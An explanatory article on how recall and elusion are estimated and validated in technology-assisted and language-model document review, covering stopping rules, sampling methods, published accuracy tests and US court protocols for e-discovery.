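Across 21 collections, the rule missed its 95% target in 3.3% of runs and saved 15% of the reading. A variant skips the random stage and treats the papers the model selected most recently as if they were a random sample. It missed the target in 1% of runs and saved 17% of the reading. The variant is safe as long as the proportion of relevant papers is at least as high among the model's selections as among the remaining papers. This was usually true in these tests but would be false for the unopened spreadsheets.

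The reviewers repeat the test after every document, and Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not derive a correction for this repetition. In a million simulated samples, the random version stopped too early about 5% of the time, the intended rate, so the repetition seems to do little harm, though a proof would still be useful.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any test that makes no assumptions about the model requires a minimum amount of reading. Suppose the lawyers want 95% confidence that a discard set of a million documents contains fewer than 1,000 relevant ones. By the rule of three, they would need to read a simple random sample of about 3,000 documents and find none relevant. Any other valid test that passes a perfect filter at least 95% of the time requires reading at least 900 documents on average, even if the lawyers choose each document based on the previous ones. A rule that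 requires much less reading must assume something about the unread documents.

### Estimating the total from overlap

Capture-recapture relies on such an assumption. Ecologists use it to count animals that they can't all catch, and it works for documents too. Suppose two lawyers search the same collection separately. One finds 60 relevant documents, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second lawyer found half of the first one's documents, so presumably also found half of all the relevant ones. That makes 100 in total:

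estimated total = first list × second list ÷ documents on both lists

Together they found 80, so they missed about 20.

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a document on the first list is no more likely than any other relevant document to be on the second. This is rarely true of searches, because some documents are easy for everyone to find. Suppose there are 100 relevant documents, 60 easy and 40 hard, and each lawyer finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each list will have about 52 documents, with about 39 on both, so the formula gives a total of about 70. Together the lawyers have found about 65, so they will believe their recall is about 94%, when it is really 65%.

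Bron and colleagues use an estimator by the statistician Anne Chao that allows some documents to be harder to find than others. Instead of several people, they use five programs that take turns to suggest documents to one reviewer. Four are different kinds of model, each with its own training examples, and the fifth picks at random. The estimate depends on how many relevant documents only one program has found (f₁) and how many exactly two have found (f₂):

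estimated total = relevant documents found + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

If many documents have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. In one simulated review, the programs had found 92 relevant papers after 500 decisions, 40 of them once and 33 twice. The estimated total was 92 + 40² ÷ (2 × 33), or about 116, and the true number was 120. The 95% interval ran from 103 to 145. The cautious version of the stopping rule uses the upper end, which puts recall at 63%, so the review would continue.

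When some documents are harder to find than others, Chao's formula gives a lower bound on the total, so recall may be lower than the formula suggests. All four models in Bron and colleagues' experiments worked from the same kind of word counts, so a document with unusual vocabulary could be hard for all of them to find. Only the random program would be likely to find it, and f₁ and f₂ don't count documents that no program finds. The shared word counts weaken Bron and colleagues' argument that their programs search independently.

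### How the rules compare

Bron and colleagues ran each rule 30 times on each of their 94 collections. The table shows how often the reviews reached 95% recall and how much of the collection people had to read. AutoStop, one of the competing rules, uses a weighted sample that favours documents near the top of the ranking. The budget rule combines a slowdown in finding relevant documents with a minimum amount of reading.

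| Rule | Runs that reached 95% recall | Average share read |
|---|---|---|
| Hypergeometric, without the random stage | 100% | 82% |
| Read half the collection | 95% | 53% |
| AutoStop, cautious version | 89% | 74% |
| 200 irrelevant in a row | 89% | 41% |
| Budget | 76% | 35% |
| Chao, cautious version | 70% | 40% |

Chao's estimator does poorly here. The rule used the upper end of a 95% interval and average recall was 96%, but 30% of the reviews still missed the target. One likely reason is that the simulation checked the estimate after every ten decisions, which gave it many chances to be too low. Stopping after 200 irrelevant papers in a row met the target more often, with about the same amount of reading.

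That doesn't make 200 a safe number, because the typical collection had only 3,000 to 5,000 papers, so 200 was around 5% of it. In a collection of a million documents, it would be 0.02%. The budget rule has a similar weakness, since Cormack and Grossman designed it for 70% recall and nobody has shown how to adjust it for other targets. Such heuristics can save a lot of reading on familiar kinds of collection, but lawyers who have to defend a recall figure still need a sample, however well the heuristic has worked elsewhere.

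Newer methods use past reviews to learn when to stop. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam, 2025) trains a single model to stop at different recall targets and reports that it was effective on six benchmark datasets. This method also depends on new collections resembling the old ones.

### Stopping when the answer is settled

Some recent work drops the recall target. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) describes a method for researchers who want to know whether a medical test is accurate enough, for instance whether it detects more than 75% of cases. The method recalculates the test's accuracy after each relevant study and stops screening once the 95% interval lies entirely above or below the threshold.

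They tried this on 135 questions from published reviews. The early answer matched the answer from all the studies for 97% of questions about false positives and 93% of those about detection, although average recall was only 31% and 42%, respectively. The method never stopped for 10% of the false-positive questions and 22% of the detection questions, so it saved no work on those. It also checks the interval after every study without correcting for the repeated checks, so chance results in the early studies may have caused some of the wrong answers.

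This is a sensible reason for a researcher with one numerical question to leave papers unread, but it wouldn't help a producing party, which owes its opponent the documents themselves. *Decision-theoretic* rules weigh the value of further reading against its cost. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) makes a related criticism of rules that certify recall, which is that they don't account for the cost of certification.

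Software makers have begun to offer stopping rules with a statistical basis. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a standalone browser tool that lets researchers choose between the hypergeometric test and stopping after a set number of irrelevant papers in a row. Many researchers still don't report which rule they used. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, 57 of the 96 published reviews that had excluded papers automatically did not state their stopping rule.

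## When the filter is a large language model

A large language model can label every document in a collection, so lawyers who use one don't need a stopping rule. The discard set is complete when the run ends, and the lawyers can sample it like any other. But the model applies the same prompt to every document, so one mistake in the prompt can make it discard thousands of relevant documents.

### How the model labels a document

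Omrani, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Bar*, describe an early version. They built the prompt from the written instructions that senior lawyers had prepared for human reviewers. They kept only the parts about relevance and about the people, organisations and terms in the case, because unnecessary text was likely to make the model less accurate. Their software sent this prompt to the model with one document at a time. The model had to quote any passages that suggested relevance, give reasons for and against, and finish with a score.

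Relativity's commercial tool, aiR for Review, works in a similar way. It gives each document a score of 4 (highly relevant), 3 (relevant), 2 (borderline), 1 (not relevant) or 0 (junk), or −1 if the attempt fails. The lawyers decide whether borderline documents count as selected. They may then read the selected documents or let the model make the final decision. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (New York Law Journal, 2026) reports that LinkedIn let the model decide in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*.

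The model may receive less information than a human reviewer would. In a test of aiR, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues (*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, 2026) found that it used only the text extracted from each document, not dates stored outside the text, the email that a file was attached to, or linked documents. About 6% of the files had no text, too little or too much, so the researchers excluded them from the test. In a real review, somebody has to read such files, or they end up in the discard set unlabeled.

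### Testing before and after the full run

Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, recommend four steps. The first three match Relativity's (2025) instructions for its own tool.

1. **Develop.** Lawyers who know the case write the prompt, try it on a small and varied set of documents, read the model's reasons and revise the wording.
2. **Validate.** They draw a random sample from the whole collection, mark it, and calculate recall, precision and elusion with confidence intervals. If the results are too poor, they go back to the first step.
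3. **Apply.** They run the prompt on every document.
4. **Test again at the end.** New documents may have arrived since the validation, the lawyers' understanding of the case may have changed, and people may have overruled some of the labels.

The early test is an advantage over active learning because the lawyers can discover a bad prompt before they pay for the full run. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest a sample of about 1,000 documents if richness is adequate. At 2% richness, that sample would contain about 20 relevant documents. If the model found 16 of them, estimated recall would be 80%, with an interval from 56% to 94%. The lawyers could use a sample this size to reject a very bad prompt, but they could not use it to promise a court 75% recall.

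### Tuning the prompt on the test sample

If the prompt fails and the lawyers rewrite it after looking at the relevant documents it missed, a second test on the same sample will probably make the new prompt look better than it is. The new prompt may catch those documents without working any better on the rest of the collection.

Choosing the best of several prompts has a similar effect. Suppose the lawyers try ten prompts, each with a true recall of 75%, on a sample with 50 relevant documents. If the misses were independent across prompts, the highest measured recall would be about 84% on average. Similar prompts tend to miss the same documents, which reduces this bias, but rewriting a prompt to catch specific documents in the sample increases it.

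The remedy is to draw a fresh random sample for each formal test. Marking 1,000 documents takes 50 hours at the TREC pace, so lawyers have a reason to do most of their tuning on small sets first. Emory's *Case Study* (2025) describes a protocol for testing aiR. The protocol used three sets of documents, according to eDiscovery Today's *Effectively Organizing Documents with GenAI* (2025). The first tested whether Emory could teach the model the concept, and the second tested whether the model had learned the concept or only memorised examples. The third was a limited random sample from the wider collection. Ahmadia and colleagues add that the person who writes the prompt should not mark the test documents or know what is in them.

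### Labels that change

A model given the same prompt can label the same document differently on different days. Cameron, in *Comment*, objects that results can differ materially within an hour. Ahmadia and colleagues call the variation minor and write that a model set to always choose its most likely response is more consistent than a human team. But that setting does not remove the variation. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* reports tests of five models run on their providers' servers with settings meant to make the output repeatable. Over ten runs of eight tasks, accuracy varied by up to 15%.

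If the changes are random, they affect individual documents much more than recall. As an extreme case, suppose a collection has 20,000 relevant documents and each has an independent 80% chance of being selected in any run. Recall would almost always be between 79% and 81%, but two runs would each find about 16,000 relevant documents and share only about 12,800 of them. The lawyers should therefore save the labels from the full run and draw the final sample from the documents that run discarded. A test on labels from another run would describe a slightly different set of documents.

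Changing the model is more serious because it can shift many labels in the same direction. Omrani and colleagues used the same prompting with GPT-4 and its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI said was better at following instructions. Of roughly 1,600 documents that human reviewers had marked as especially important, GPT-4 rejected 75 and GPT-4 Turbo rejected 258. Estimated recall for the whole review fell from 96% to 89% with the newer model, while precision was almost the same.

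Relativity (2026) warns customers that outputs may differ after an update even if the prompt stays the same. Ahmadia and colleagues advise that a new test may be necessary if the model, the prompt or the collection changes. After a model update, the lawyers can reuse the old human marks as long as nobody has tuned a prompt on them. They only have to run the new model on the same sample and recalculate recall. If they revise the prompt in response, they need a fresh sample.

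### When one mistake removes a whole class

A model that applies the same prompt to every document may wrongly reject a whole type of document, whereas human reviewers make different mistakes, so one may let through what another would reject. Keeling and colleagues also used aiR to tag documents by issue, and one of the ten issues appeared mostly in spreadsheets and charts. Human reviewers had tagged 57 documents with that issue, and the model tagged only 13 of those. The model also had trouble with checklists, because the extracted text did not show which boxes were ticked.

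Misleading wording can do the same. Suppose the lawyers ask for documents that "discuss" a price increase, and the model rejects all 500 price lists that show the new prices without discussing them. If the model finds 18,000 of the collection's 20,000 relevant documents, recall is 90% overall but zero for the price lists.

The discard set has 900,000 documents. A random sample of 1,500 would contain none of the price lists about 43% of the time. If it contained one, the lawyers might easily take it for an isolated error.

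Sampling by document type makes the gap much easier to find. Suppose the price lists are all spreadsheets and the discard set includes 10,000 spreadsheets. The simple random sample would contain about 17 of them. If the lawyers instead reserved 100 of the 1,500 places for spreadsheets, they would find five price lists on average, with only a 0.6% chance of finding none. They would read the same number of documents, but would have to weight the results when calculating elusion.

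A language model's poor results on spreadsheets and checklists are a good reason to use a stratified sample. Lawyers can also group documents by date, employee or topic, using software that groups documents with similar vocabulary. Grouping helps only if the missed documents are concentrated in one of the groups. Price lists scattered through ordinary emails would be as hard to find as before.

Once the lawyers have found a mistake of this kind, it is easier to correct than a human team's mistakes. They can search the model's reasons for similar explanations, change one sentence in the prompt and run the model again on the discard set.

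### Using a second model to mark the discards

People can read only a small sample of the discards, whereas a second model can read them all. It may well find relevant documents that the first one missed, and lawyers can add these to the production after checking them. But counting them does not give a reliable estimate of how many relevant documents remain.

One reason is false alarms, which can inflate a model's count just as they inflate a human marker's. The other is that the two models may make the same mistakes, especially if they had similar training or use the same prompt. In the price-list example, the first model missed 2,000 relevant documents, including the 500 price lists. A second model might find 80% of the other 1,500 and still reject every price list, in which case the models' agreement would make the lawyers more confident but no more likely to be right.

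A small human-marked sample can correct the second model's count. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and for elusion the formula is:

elusion = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ)

- N is the number of documents in the discard set. The first sum covers all of them.
- n is the number of documents in a random sample that a person has marked. The second sum covers only these.
- f is 1 if the second model labels a document relevant and 0 if it does not.
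- y is 1 if the person marks it relevant and 0 if not.

The first term is the machine's estimate of elusion, and the second is its average error in the sample. Suppose the second model labels 54,000 of the 900,000 discards as relevant, or 6%. The lawyers read 1,500 discards and find that the model wrongly labeled 24 as relevant and 9 as irrelevant. The correction is (9 − 24) ÷ 1,500, or −1 percentage point, so estimated elusion is 5%, or 45,000 missed documents. The margin of error is about 6,700 documents. Without the model's labels, the margin would be about 9,900, and the lawyers would have to read roughly 3,250 discards to reduce it to 6,700.

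The gain disappears when relevant documents are rare. If elusion is 0.2% and the second model wrongly accepts 1% of irrelevant documents, the formula more than doubles the margin of error, because the model's labels add more noise than information. A refined version multiplies each f by a number between 0 and 1, which reduces the second model's influence when its labels are unreliable.

Another option is to use the model's labels to choose which documents people read. Omrani and colleagues had GPT-4 label about 3,300 documents, then grouped them by the model's labels and the human reviewers' earlier decisions. They gave senior lawyers 547 documents sampled from these groups and scaled up each group's results to the group's full size, as in any stratified sample.

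Both methods need people to read some documents that the second model rejected, because those include the mistakes both models made. Neither method makes a rare class easy to find. If both models reject the 500 price lists, a random human sample of 1,500 will still contain none of them 43% of the time. The estimate of elusion will then be slightly too low, and the error won't be visible in the calculation.

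### Recall results so far

Omrani and colleagues tested their system during a US lawsuit, and Keeling and colleagues used documents from a closed regulatory investigation. The rows for different matters are not directly comparable.

| Matter | Reviewer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | GPT-4 | 96% | 60% |
| Lawsuit | GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 61% |
| Lawsuit | First-level human reviewers | 55% | 91% |
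| Investigation | aiR, without borderline documents | 84% | 85% |
| Investigation | aiR, with borderline documents | 96% | 58% |

Employees of Relativity and Redgrave Data ran the first test as part of developing a commercial product. The collection had 133,638 documents, but the comparison with human reviewers covers only the 118,534 they had already read. The model worked from the lawyers' original instructions without tuning, so leakage is not a concern.

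The 96% recall is less impressive than it looks. The published sample counts imply that about 45% of the documents were relevant and that GPT-4 selected about 72% of all the documents. A filter that selected 72% of the documents at random would have had about 72% recall.

The human reviewers' 55% recall depends heavily on how the senior lawyers marked the sample, and the lawyers could see both the reviewers' decisions and the model's output. Of 90 sampled documents that the reviewers had rejected and GPT-4 had selected, the lawyers marked 38 as relevant. Scaled up, these 38 account for about 23,000 of the 24,000 relevant documents that the reviewers missed. If the model's explanations had led the lawyers to wrongly mark half of the 38 as relevant, the reviewers' true recall would be about 70%. GPT-4's recall would still be about 95%, but its precision would drop to 47%. Omrani and colleagues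 also note that the reviewers' work went through further quality control before the documents were handed over.

Keeling and colleagues are lawyers at Redgrave. They tuned their prompt on two sets of 50 documents before the test on 1,600. Two attorneys who had led the original review split the 1,600 between them and decided each document without deferring to the earlier labels. However, the same two had settled disagreements during the tuning, so the prompt already reflected their views. (A draft by Keeling and colleagues gave recall of 89%, which the published article replaced with 84%.)

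Of the 90 relevant documents that aiR failed to select, it labelled 69 borderline, 10 "not relevant" and 2 junk, and the other 9 produced errors. Only 16 documents produced errors in total, and more than half were relevant, so lawyers should not leave such documents in the discard set. The researchers also excluded 6% of the files beforehand. If those files contained relevant documents at the same rate as the rest and nobody read them, recall without borderline documents would be 79%, not 84%.

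In the later Redgrave study, recall was 64% for active learning and 88% for the language model, but human decisions had lowered only the active learning figure. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed the results. With the reviewers' decisions applied to both methods, recall was 64% for active learning and 59.5% for the language model. Without those decisions, it was 97% and 88%.

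The second comparison favors active learning. The tool had passed 34,409 of the 45,004 documents to reviewers, so its precision without them would have been only about 9%, compared with 29% for the language model. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that using the tool this way would probably cost too much. Their better evidence comes from an older machine-learning method, which roughly matched the language model's recall and precision after being trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions. They developed that method themselves and tested it on only one collection.

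Language models can reach high recall, but these tests do not show that they find more than well-designed active learning. Their main advantage may be that they need fewer human decisions. The models in the first two tests are also old. Keeling and colleagues believed that aiR was using a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, while Relativity's 2026 list includes GPT-5.2. Newer models may well do better, but lawyers need to test them on their own documents to know by how much.

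### Summaries and chronologies

Cameron's *Comment* responds to a mock hearing at a 2026 legal conference. Andrew Peck, the retired judge who decided *Da Silva Moore*, ruled at the hearing that validation statistics were enough to approve a review by a language model. Cameron argues that recall and precision show whether the right documents were selected but not whether the model interpreted them correctly. A summary can leave out the most important sentence of a document the filter found, and a chronology can omit a witness. He also thinks lawyers should not use these models to decide what to hand over until independent tests show they are at least as reliable as TAR.

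Ahmadia and colleagues answer that the familiar framework "applies equally" to generative AI, because a sample measures the results whatever technology produced them. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the court in *Schulte* likewise described aiR as "a form of technology-assisted review". This reply is convincing for yes-or-no labels. A blind random sample from the lawyers' own collection is better evidence about their review than a benchmark on other people's documents, though a benchmark would help them choose a tool.

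The reply does not cover summaries. Relativity says recall and precision are the right measures for classifying documents, but that its tool for writing answers from several documents does something "fundamentally different".

People can still measure what a summary omits by counting facts instead of documents. *Gavel* (2026) evaluates summaries of court cases against a checklist of the information they should contain. Across 12 models, omissions were a bigger problem than made-up information. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro included 64% of the checklist information for the shortest cases. For the longest cases, which were about 16 times as long, it included 48%, though its precision did not fall.

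Lawyers could test a chronology in a similar way, by drawing a random sample of relevant documents, having someone list the facts that belong in the chronology, and checking how many of them it includes. If the filter found 90% of the relevant documents and the chronology contained 60% of the facts in those documents, someone who read only the chronology would see about 54% of the facts, or more if some appeared in several documents. The lawyers would have to test the exact version they intend to use, because Relativity (2026) warns that its case-strategy tool may extract a different number of facts from the same document each time.

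## Validation protocols in court orders

In a large US lawsuit, a written protocol usually sets out how a party producing documents will search its files and test the result. The two sides negotiate it, and a judge decides whatever they can't agree on. Once the judge signs it, both sides must follow it. Several recent protocols borrow from one that a federal court in Illinois adopted in January 2018 for *In re Broiler Chicken*, an antitrust case about the price of chicken.

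### The Broiler Chicken protocol

*Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (Gilbert, 2018) adopted a validation procedure written by the special master, Maura Grossman (of Grossman and Cormack). The procedure applies to every review in the case, with or without TAR, and starts when a producing party reasonably believes it has found substantially all the responsive documents.

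1. The producing party divides its documents into three groups: those the review identified as responsive, those a person read and rejected, and those that TAR excluded from human review.
2. It draws random samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents from these groups. (If people read everything and there is no TAR group, it draws 2,500 from the rejected documents.)
3. It mixes the 3,000 documents together and removes any sign of where each came from or what anyone decided about it.
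4. A lawyer who knows the case marks each document as responsive or not.
5. The other side and the special master receive a table of all 3,000 documents, showing each one's group and the expert's decision. They also receive the recall estimate and a copy of every responsive document in the sample that the review had missed, unless it is privileged.
6. The two sides discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If the rejected or unread groups still hold many responsive documents that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the review continues and the producing party repeats the validation as needed. The special master settles disagreements, and either side can ask the court to reconsider.

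The recall estimate uses the three-group formula for a stratified sample, which scales each sample's result up to the size of its group. Suppose a review of a million documents marked 50,000 as responsive, rejected 100,000 and left 850,000 unread. The expert finds 450, 25 and 24 responsive documents in the samples from these three groups. Scaling up these counts gives estimates of 45,000 responsive documents correctly marked, 5,000 wrongly rejected and 10,200 left unread, so estimated recall is about 75%.

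An appendix to the order describes recall of about 70% to 80% as "consistent with, but not the sole indicator of," an adequate review. Adequacy also depends on how many documents the review missed and what they were, so a review that falls somewhat short of that range can be adequate, and one that reaches it can be inadequate. Missing 10,000 copies of a newsletter may not matter, but missing one email in which two competitors agree on a price could decide the case.

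Statistical uncertainty is another reason not to treat 70% as a pass mark. In the example, the 95% interval runs from roughly 69% to 80%, which covers the whole suggested range. The order doesn't require an interval, so parties who see only "75%" may not realise how uncertain it is. The range also applies only to blind marking by an expert. Equally competent teams would each accept no more than about 70% of the documents the other marked relevant, so 75% on this test is a better result than 75% from the reviewers' own marks on an elusion sample.

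The procedure leaves two gaps. The expert may be one of the lawyers who worked on the review, if they mark the sample blind. The other side receives the documents the expert accepted but not the ones the expert rejected, so it can't tell whether the expert applied too narrow a standard.

The larger gap comes before the sampling, because the protocol defines the collection as what remains after keyword searches and other culling, and assumes that its adequacy has already been established. The order separately required the parties to negotiate keywords in rounds, and let the requesting side ask for a limited number of employees' emails to go to TAR without a keyword search. These rules may well have improved the keywords, but nobody had to measure what the keywords excluded.

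### When the two sides disagree about the sample

A sample settles little if the parties can't agree which documents in it are relevant. In the litigation over 3M's Combat Arms earplugs, the parties ran an elusion test on the TAR model. *Pretrial Order No. 44* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2020) records that they met several times and still could not agree how many relevant documents the sample contained.

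Such a disagreement can change the result considerably. Suppose a review has found 30,000 relevant documents and left a million unread, and the lawyers sample 2,400 of the unread ones. If the plaintiffs count 28 relevant documents in the sample and the defendants count 14, estimated recall is 72% by the plaintiffs' count and 84% by the defendants'.

The 3M parties dealt with the problem by agreeing to read more documents. They treated 28 of the sampled documents as relevant, but only for training a second model, and left one other document out of the training altogether. Both sides also marked 1,500 new training documents:

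- 900 at random from the 250,000 documents that had scored just below the original cut-off
- 100 to which the original model had given a score of exactly 50
- 500 that matched search terms on five topics

If they disagreed about any of these, the court would decide. The second model then ranked the documents that nobody had read, and the defendants had to review at least 5,000 from the top. After that they could stop once a batch of 1,000 contained fewer than 45 responsive documents, or once they had produced another 32,500 documents.

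Defendants can lower such a rate by interpreting relevance narrowly. The agreement therefore required both sides to read the next 1,000 documents together if the defendants stopped the review because of the low rate. The review would resume if they found at least 65 relevant documents. The difference between 45 and 65 left some room for honest disagreement.

This was a practical way to end the deadlock, and it probably found documents that further argument about the sample would not have. But it replaced the first model's unfinished validation instead of completing it. The parties agreed in advance to accept the process as reasonable once they had followed the steps, without another recall estimate. A rate below 4.5% in the last batch can occur at very different levels of recall.

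*BCBSM v. Walgreen*, a dispute over drug prices and payments by health insurers, used a neutral expert instead. eDiscovery Today's *Preliminary Diagnostic Protocol Devised by Special Master to Assess Plaintiff Productions* (2023) describes how Grossman, again as special master, examined complaints about what 28 plaintiffs had produced. She worked out a diagnostic protocol with the parties, which the plaintiffs had to carry out in full. She did the calculations herself and gave both sides the results for comment.

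In response to the diagnosis, Grossman ordered further documents in January 2024 from employees whose files the plaintiffs had already searched and from 13 additional people, according to eDiscovery Today's *Remediation Protocol Devised by Special Master to Supplement Plaintiff Productions* (2024). Sampling the existing collections could not have measured what was missed in files that nobody had searched. Having a neutral person do the arithmetic prevents disputes about formulas, but the result still depends on who marks the documents.

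### Testing search terms and TAR together

The assumption that the keyword cull was sound was challenged in *In re Diisocyanates*, an antitrust case about chemicals used in polyurethane foam. Five defendants had collected more than ten million documents. They planned to cull these with search terms, run active learning on the documents that remained, and stop once they had found 70% of the relevant documents they expected that set to contain. They would then use an elusion sample to test whether they had reached 70%.

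The plaintiffs, with Grossman as their expert, wanted a larger version of the *Broiler Chicken* sample. It would have included 500 documents marked responsive, 1,500 that reviewers had rejected, 1,500 that TAR had excluded and 1,500 that the search terms had excluded. The special master, retired judge James Francis, recommended that the court refuse both plans.

In *Report and Recommendation*, Francis (2021) called it "plainly unreasonable" to calculate recall for TAR alone. In an example he took from Grossman, search terms and TAR each have 70% recall, so a party that measured only TAR would report 70% even though it had found less than half of the responsive documents. The defendants answered that the plaintiffs had already accepted 70%. Francis found that the two sides generally agreed that courts often consider 70% to 80% reasonable, but had not agreed on which documents the percentage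 should cover.

He also faulted the defendants for ignoring the last batches that active learning had sent to reviewers. If those batches contained only trivial invoices, there would be little reason to continue, but important documents would justify reading more. Checking the last batches helps show whether the next few are worth the money, but it can't replace a random sample, because the model chose the documents.

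Francis thought the plaintiffs were asking for too much. They wanted the review to continue until two successive batches contained no more than 5–10% responsive documents, none of them new in kind or more than marginally relevant. He considered a rigid limit arbitrary, since a batch might be full of responsive but worthless invoices. He also refused to make the defendants count reviewers' mistakes. Courts had generally not required this, he wrote, and they could allow for the mistakes by raising the target. If 70% was reasonable with human error included, perhaps 72% or 75% would be reasonable without it.

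That adjustment looks much too small. The gaps in the Irish and Redgrave studies were mostly 16 points or more, and they varied too much for any fixed allowance to work. But Francis didn't have these studies in 2021, and he was right that producing parties should catch reviewers' mistakes during the review, while they can still correct them.

The defendants then promised to validate the search terms and TAR together. According to the law firm Sidley, the court let them use their own search terms and TAR methods because of this promise. It ordered them to identify the relevant documents from the last two batches and disclose their recall figure and the calculations behind it. When the plaintiffs asked again for a ruling on the search terms, Francis replied in January 2022 that the "ship has sailed".

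This bargain let the defendants choose their method in return for a test of the result, which is a sensible way to avoid arguing about individual words. For instance, the defendants had wanted the phrase "in person" to count only in documents that also named a competitor. Francis objected that an employee is just as likely to write about meeting "Joe" as to name the competitor. A sample of the excluded documents would show roughly how much relevant material such limits had removed.

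The drawback is that the result arrives late. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*, the agency asked a judge in July 2026 to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that the judge refused because Uber had only 11 days left to finish its production. A party that discovers a bad keyword search at that stage may not have time to redo it.

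### The Uber passenger litigation

A separate set of lawsuits against Uber over sexual assaults on passengers produced more detailed rulings. In *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets the two sides' drafts side by side and chooses between them clause by clause.

The court let Uber apply search terms before TAR, which the plaintiffs had wanted to forbid, and did not require it to negotiate a training set, because active learning doesn't need one. But the court preferred the plaintiffs' wording on when to stop. Uber had proposed to pause after "two reasonably sized review batches" with no more than 10% responsive documents. The plaintiffs' version required consecutive batches, taken from the top of the ranking and containing at least 1,000 documents in total.

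The validation terms closed some of the gaps in the *Broiler Chicken* protocol. The plaintiffs' reviewers could read every non-privileged document in the sample, including those Uber's side had rejected, without knowing how Uber had marked them. The two sides would log their disagreements, try to resolve them and take any that remained to the court. Uber objected that this gave the plaintiffs too much say in its search, but the court considered the process a suitable way to check the production under Rule 26(g).

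Uber also had to validate its search terms and discuss with the plaintiffs how to establish an appropriate level of end-to-end recall, measured against the collection before any search terms were applied. The order did not specify that level. Uber could not apply text-based filters to images, videos and other files that text searches can't handle if it reasonably believed they were responsive.

The plaintiffs' draft required the parties to discuss further searching if estimated recall was below 80%, or if the responsive documents in the discard sample were new in kind or significant. Uber argued that no conceivable TAR process was likely to meet that figure. The court kept the 80% trigger but added two sentences, close to those in *Broiler Chicken*, so that nobody would treat it as a pass mark. Under these, recall below 80%, or even below 70%, would not necessarily make the review inadequate,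 and recall between 70% and 80% would not necessarily make it adequate.

The March 2024 order doesn't support ACEDS's description of this case as one of two in which a court rejected validation by an elusion sample alone. Uber's own draft already promised to report results for documents that reviewers had accepted, those they had rejected and those nobody had read. The court mainly changed who could check those results and what would follow from them. In April, Cisneros (2024) confirmed in *Order Resolving Outstanding ESI Protocol Disputes* that the March order had settled most of the protocol disputes.

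Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article and was the plaintiffs' expert, adds that the court required the *Broiler Chicken* sample sizes. He cites a filing from May 2024, so the sizes may come from the final protocol, which the parties had yet to submit in March.

### Insulin Pricing

*In re Insulin Pricing*, the other case on Forrest's list, is a genuine refusal. Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits, proposed to use active learning. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) lists the disputed points as training, the stopping criterion, validation, disclosure of the validation documents and the recall target.

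Express Scripts wanted to rely on an elusion sample for validation. Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh wrote in April 2025 that she was reluctant to impose a requesting party's methods, because a producing party is normally best placed to choose its own. But Express Scripts still had to convince her that its choice was reasonable, and "on this limited record" it had not. She feared that its method would produce "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations".

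In the passage ACEDS quotes from the order, Singh told Express Scripts to follow the validation process and recall calculation from *Broiler Chicken*, with a sample from "the full TAR document universe". This contradicts the report in Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* that the court avoided dictating a method. The prescribed method is narrower than the end-to-end test in the Uber case, since documents removed before TAR would not be part of the TAR universe.

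The evidence Express Scripts gave the judge failed to show that an elusion sample was enough, but the ruling doesn't rule out that another party could show this, for example by separately sampling the documents its reviewers had rejected.

### James v. Cerebras Systems

A protocol signed by Magistrate Judge Robert Illman on July 6, 2026 applies the same ideas to review by language models. The two sides wrote it for *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which authors are suing an AI chip maker over language models that it allegedly trained on pirated books. In *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, Twigger describes it as the first agreed protocol she has seen that gives such reviews their own rules.

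A party that lets a language model decide which documents to produce has to disclose:

- the model, its version and where it runs
- how the party selected the documents for the model, which types of file it left out and how it reviewed those instead
- all prompts, with any later change marked up and sent to the other side within three business days
- the score thresholds and the number of documents in each category
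- richness, recall, precision and elusion.

A party can withhold a proprietary prompt but must log it and let the other side's lawyers inspect it. If the party also uses search terms on the same documents, it must say so beforehand, compare the number of hits with and without this extra filter, and let the other side sample the documents the combination excluded.

To validate the review, the party samples the documents that the model rejected, at 95% confidence and with a margin of error of 2 points. If elusion exceeds 3%, the parties must confer and take corrective measures. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes 3% as a maximum elusion rate, but exceeding it does not automatically invalidate the review.

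An elusion threshold of 3% is very lenient in many collections, though Twigger considers it "pretty aggressive". Suppose a collection of 1,000,000 documents contains 50,000 relevant ones, and the model discards 960,000 documents. At 3% elusion, the model has missed 28,800 relevant documents and found 21,200. Recall is about 42%, and the parties still have no duty to confer.

The table keeps the discard set at 960,000 and changes the number of relevant documents.

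| Relevant documents in the collection | Recall at 3% elusion | Elusion at 75% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 42% | 1.3% |
| 40,000 | 28% | 1.0% |
| 30,000 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 20,000 | Elusion can't reach 3% | 0.5% |

In the last row, a model that found no relevant documents would have an elusion rate of only 2.1%. The trigger works as a check on recall only if relevant documents are fairly common.

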